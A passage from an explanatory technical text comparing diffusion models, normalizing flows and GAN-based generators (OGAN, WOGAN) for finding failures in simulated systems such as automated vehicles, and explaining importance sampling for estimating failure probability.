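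The diffusion model covered more kinds of collision than the cross-entropy method in every scenario where both produced collisions. But at least 98% of its tests were safe in every scenario except the south one. Wang and colleagues explain that a model that covers less likely failures must also generate more tests that find no failure. The diffusion model also missed more than half of the known collisions in the west scenario.

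They describe training rounds of 256 simulations each, so 5 to 30 rounds take roughly 1,500 to 8,000 simulations per direction. That is much closer to WOGAN's budget than DiFS's is. Training took between 16 and 90 hours on an older graphics card.

Diffusion models do not solve the problem of flat or stepped robustness. DiFS trains on tests whose robustness falls below a quantile. This selection depends only on how the tests rank, so the tiny scale of the chasing-cars requirement would matter less. But if most tests have exactly the same robustness, the quantile cannot separate better tests from worse ones. On the pacemaker, DiFS could face much the same difficulty that Peltomäki and Porres expect for WOGAN.

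Neither study compares its model with OGAN or WOGAN, and neither generates tests that must meet validity rules like those for roads. It is therefore unknown whether a diffusion model would beat a GAN given the same budget of 300 or 1,500 simulations.

### Normalizing flows and the probability of failure

A normalizing flow is a generator that can run backwards. It turns a random vector z into a test x = f(z), and the inverse function recovers z from x. This makes it possible to calculate how densely the flow generates tests around x:

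q(x) = p_z(f⁻¹(x)) · |det ∂f⁻¹(x)/∂x|.

The first factor is the density of the random vector, and the second accounts for how much the flow stretches or compresses the space at that point. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) points out that GANs do not provide such an explicit density.

The flow's density q(x) can be used to estimate how often a system would fail in operation. Let p(x) be the density with which an input x occurs in use. A tester can draw tests from the flow, which produces failures much more often than normal use would, and correct for this by giving each failure the weight p(x)/q(x). The average weight over all tests, counting passed tests as 0, estimates the failure probability. For example, if 400 of 1,000 tests fail and the failures have an average weight of 0.0005, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.0002, or one failure in 5,000 uses. *Flow to Rare Events* applies this technique,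 called importance sampling, to automated vehicles.

OGAN and WOGAN cannot give such an estimate because they have no q(x). They also don't use p(x), since the tester specifies only the permitted ranges. For the levitation controller, someone would first have to say how often each sequence of reference heights occurs in practice.

An invertible generator, such as a normalizing flow, also allows more varied tests. Its random vector has as many entries as the test, so its tests are not restricted to a 20-dimensional surface, as OGAN's are for the chasing cars. The flow can still miss some failures. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) reports that searching among the random vectors, where the failure region has a simpler shape, produced failures closer to their true distribution on several simulated autonomous systems.

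Flows also need training data. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) mentions NOFIS, a method that approaches failure through a sequence of nested events, for example robustness below 0.4, then below 0.2, then below 0, much like the falling thresholds in DiFS. Delecki and colleagues add that two earlier flow methods need a differentiable simulator, so they can't be used with a black-box one.

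Any of these generators is hard to train when failures are scarce. Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, explain that a model trained on a few recorded failures may fit their accidental details, while strong prior assumptions may keep it from learning what is distinctive about them. Their method, CALNF, regularises the flow to balance these two risks, and they used it to study the 2022 scheduling crisis at Southwest Airlines. A tester with a simulator has an advantage over them, because the tester can check every generated failure and add it to the data. On the looser levitation requirement, however, random search found no violation in 90,000 simulations, so a flow would have to start from passed tests, as OGAN and WOGAN do.
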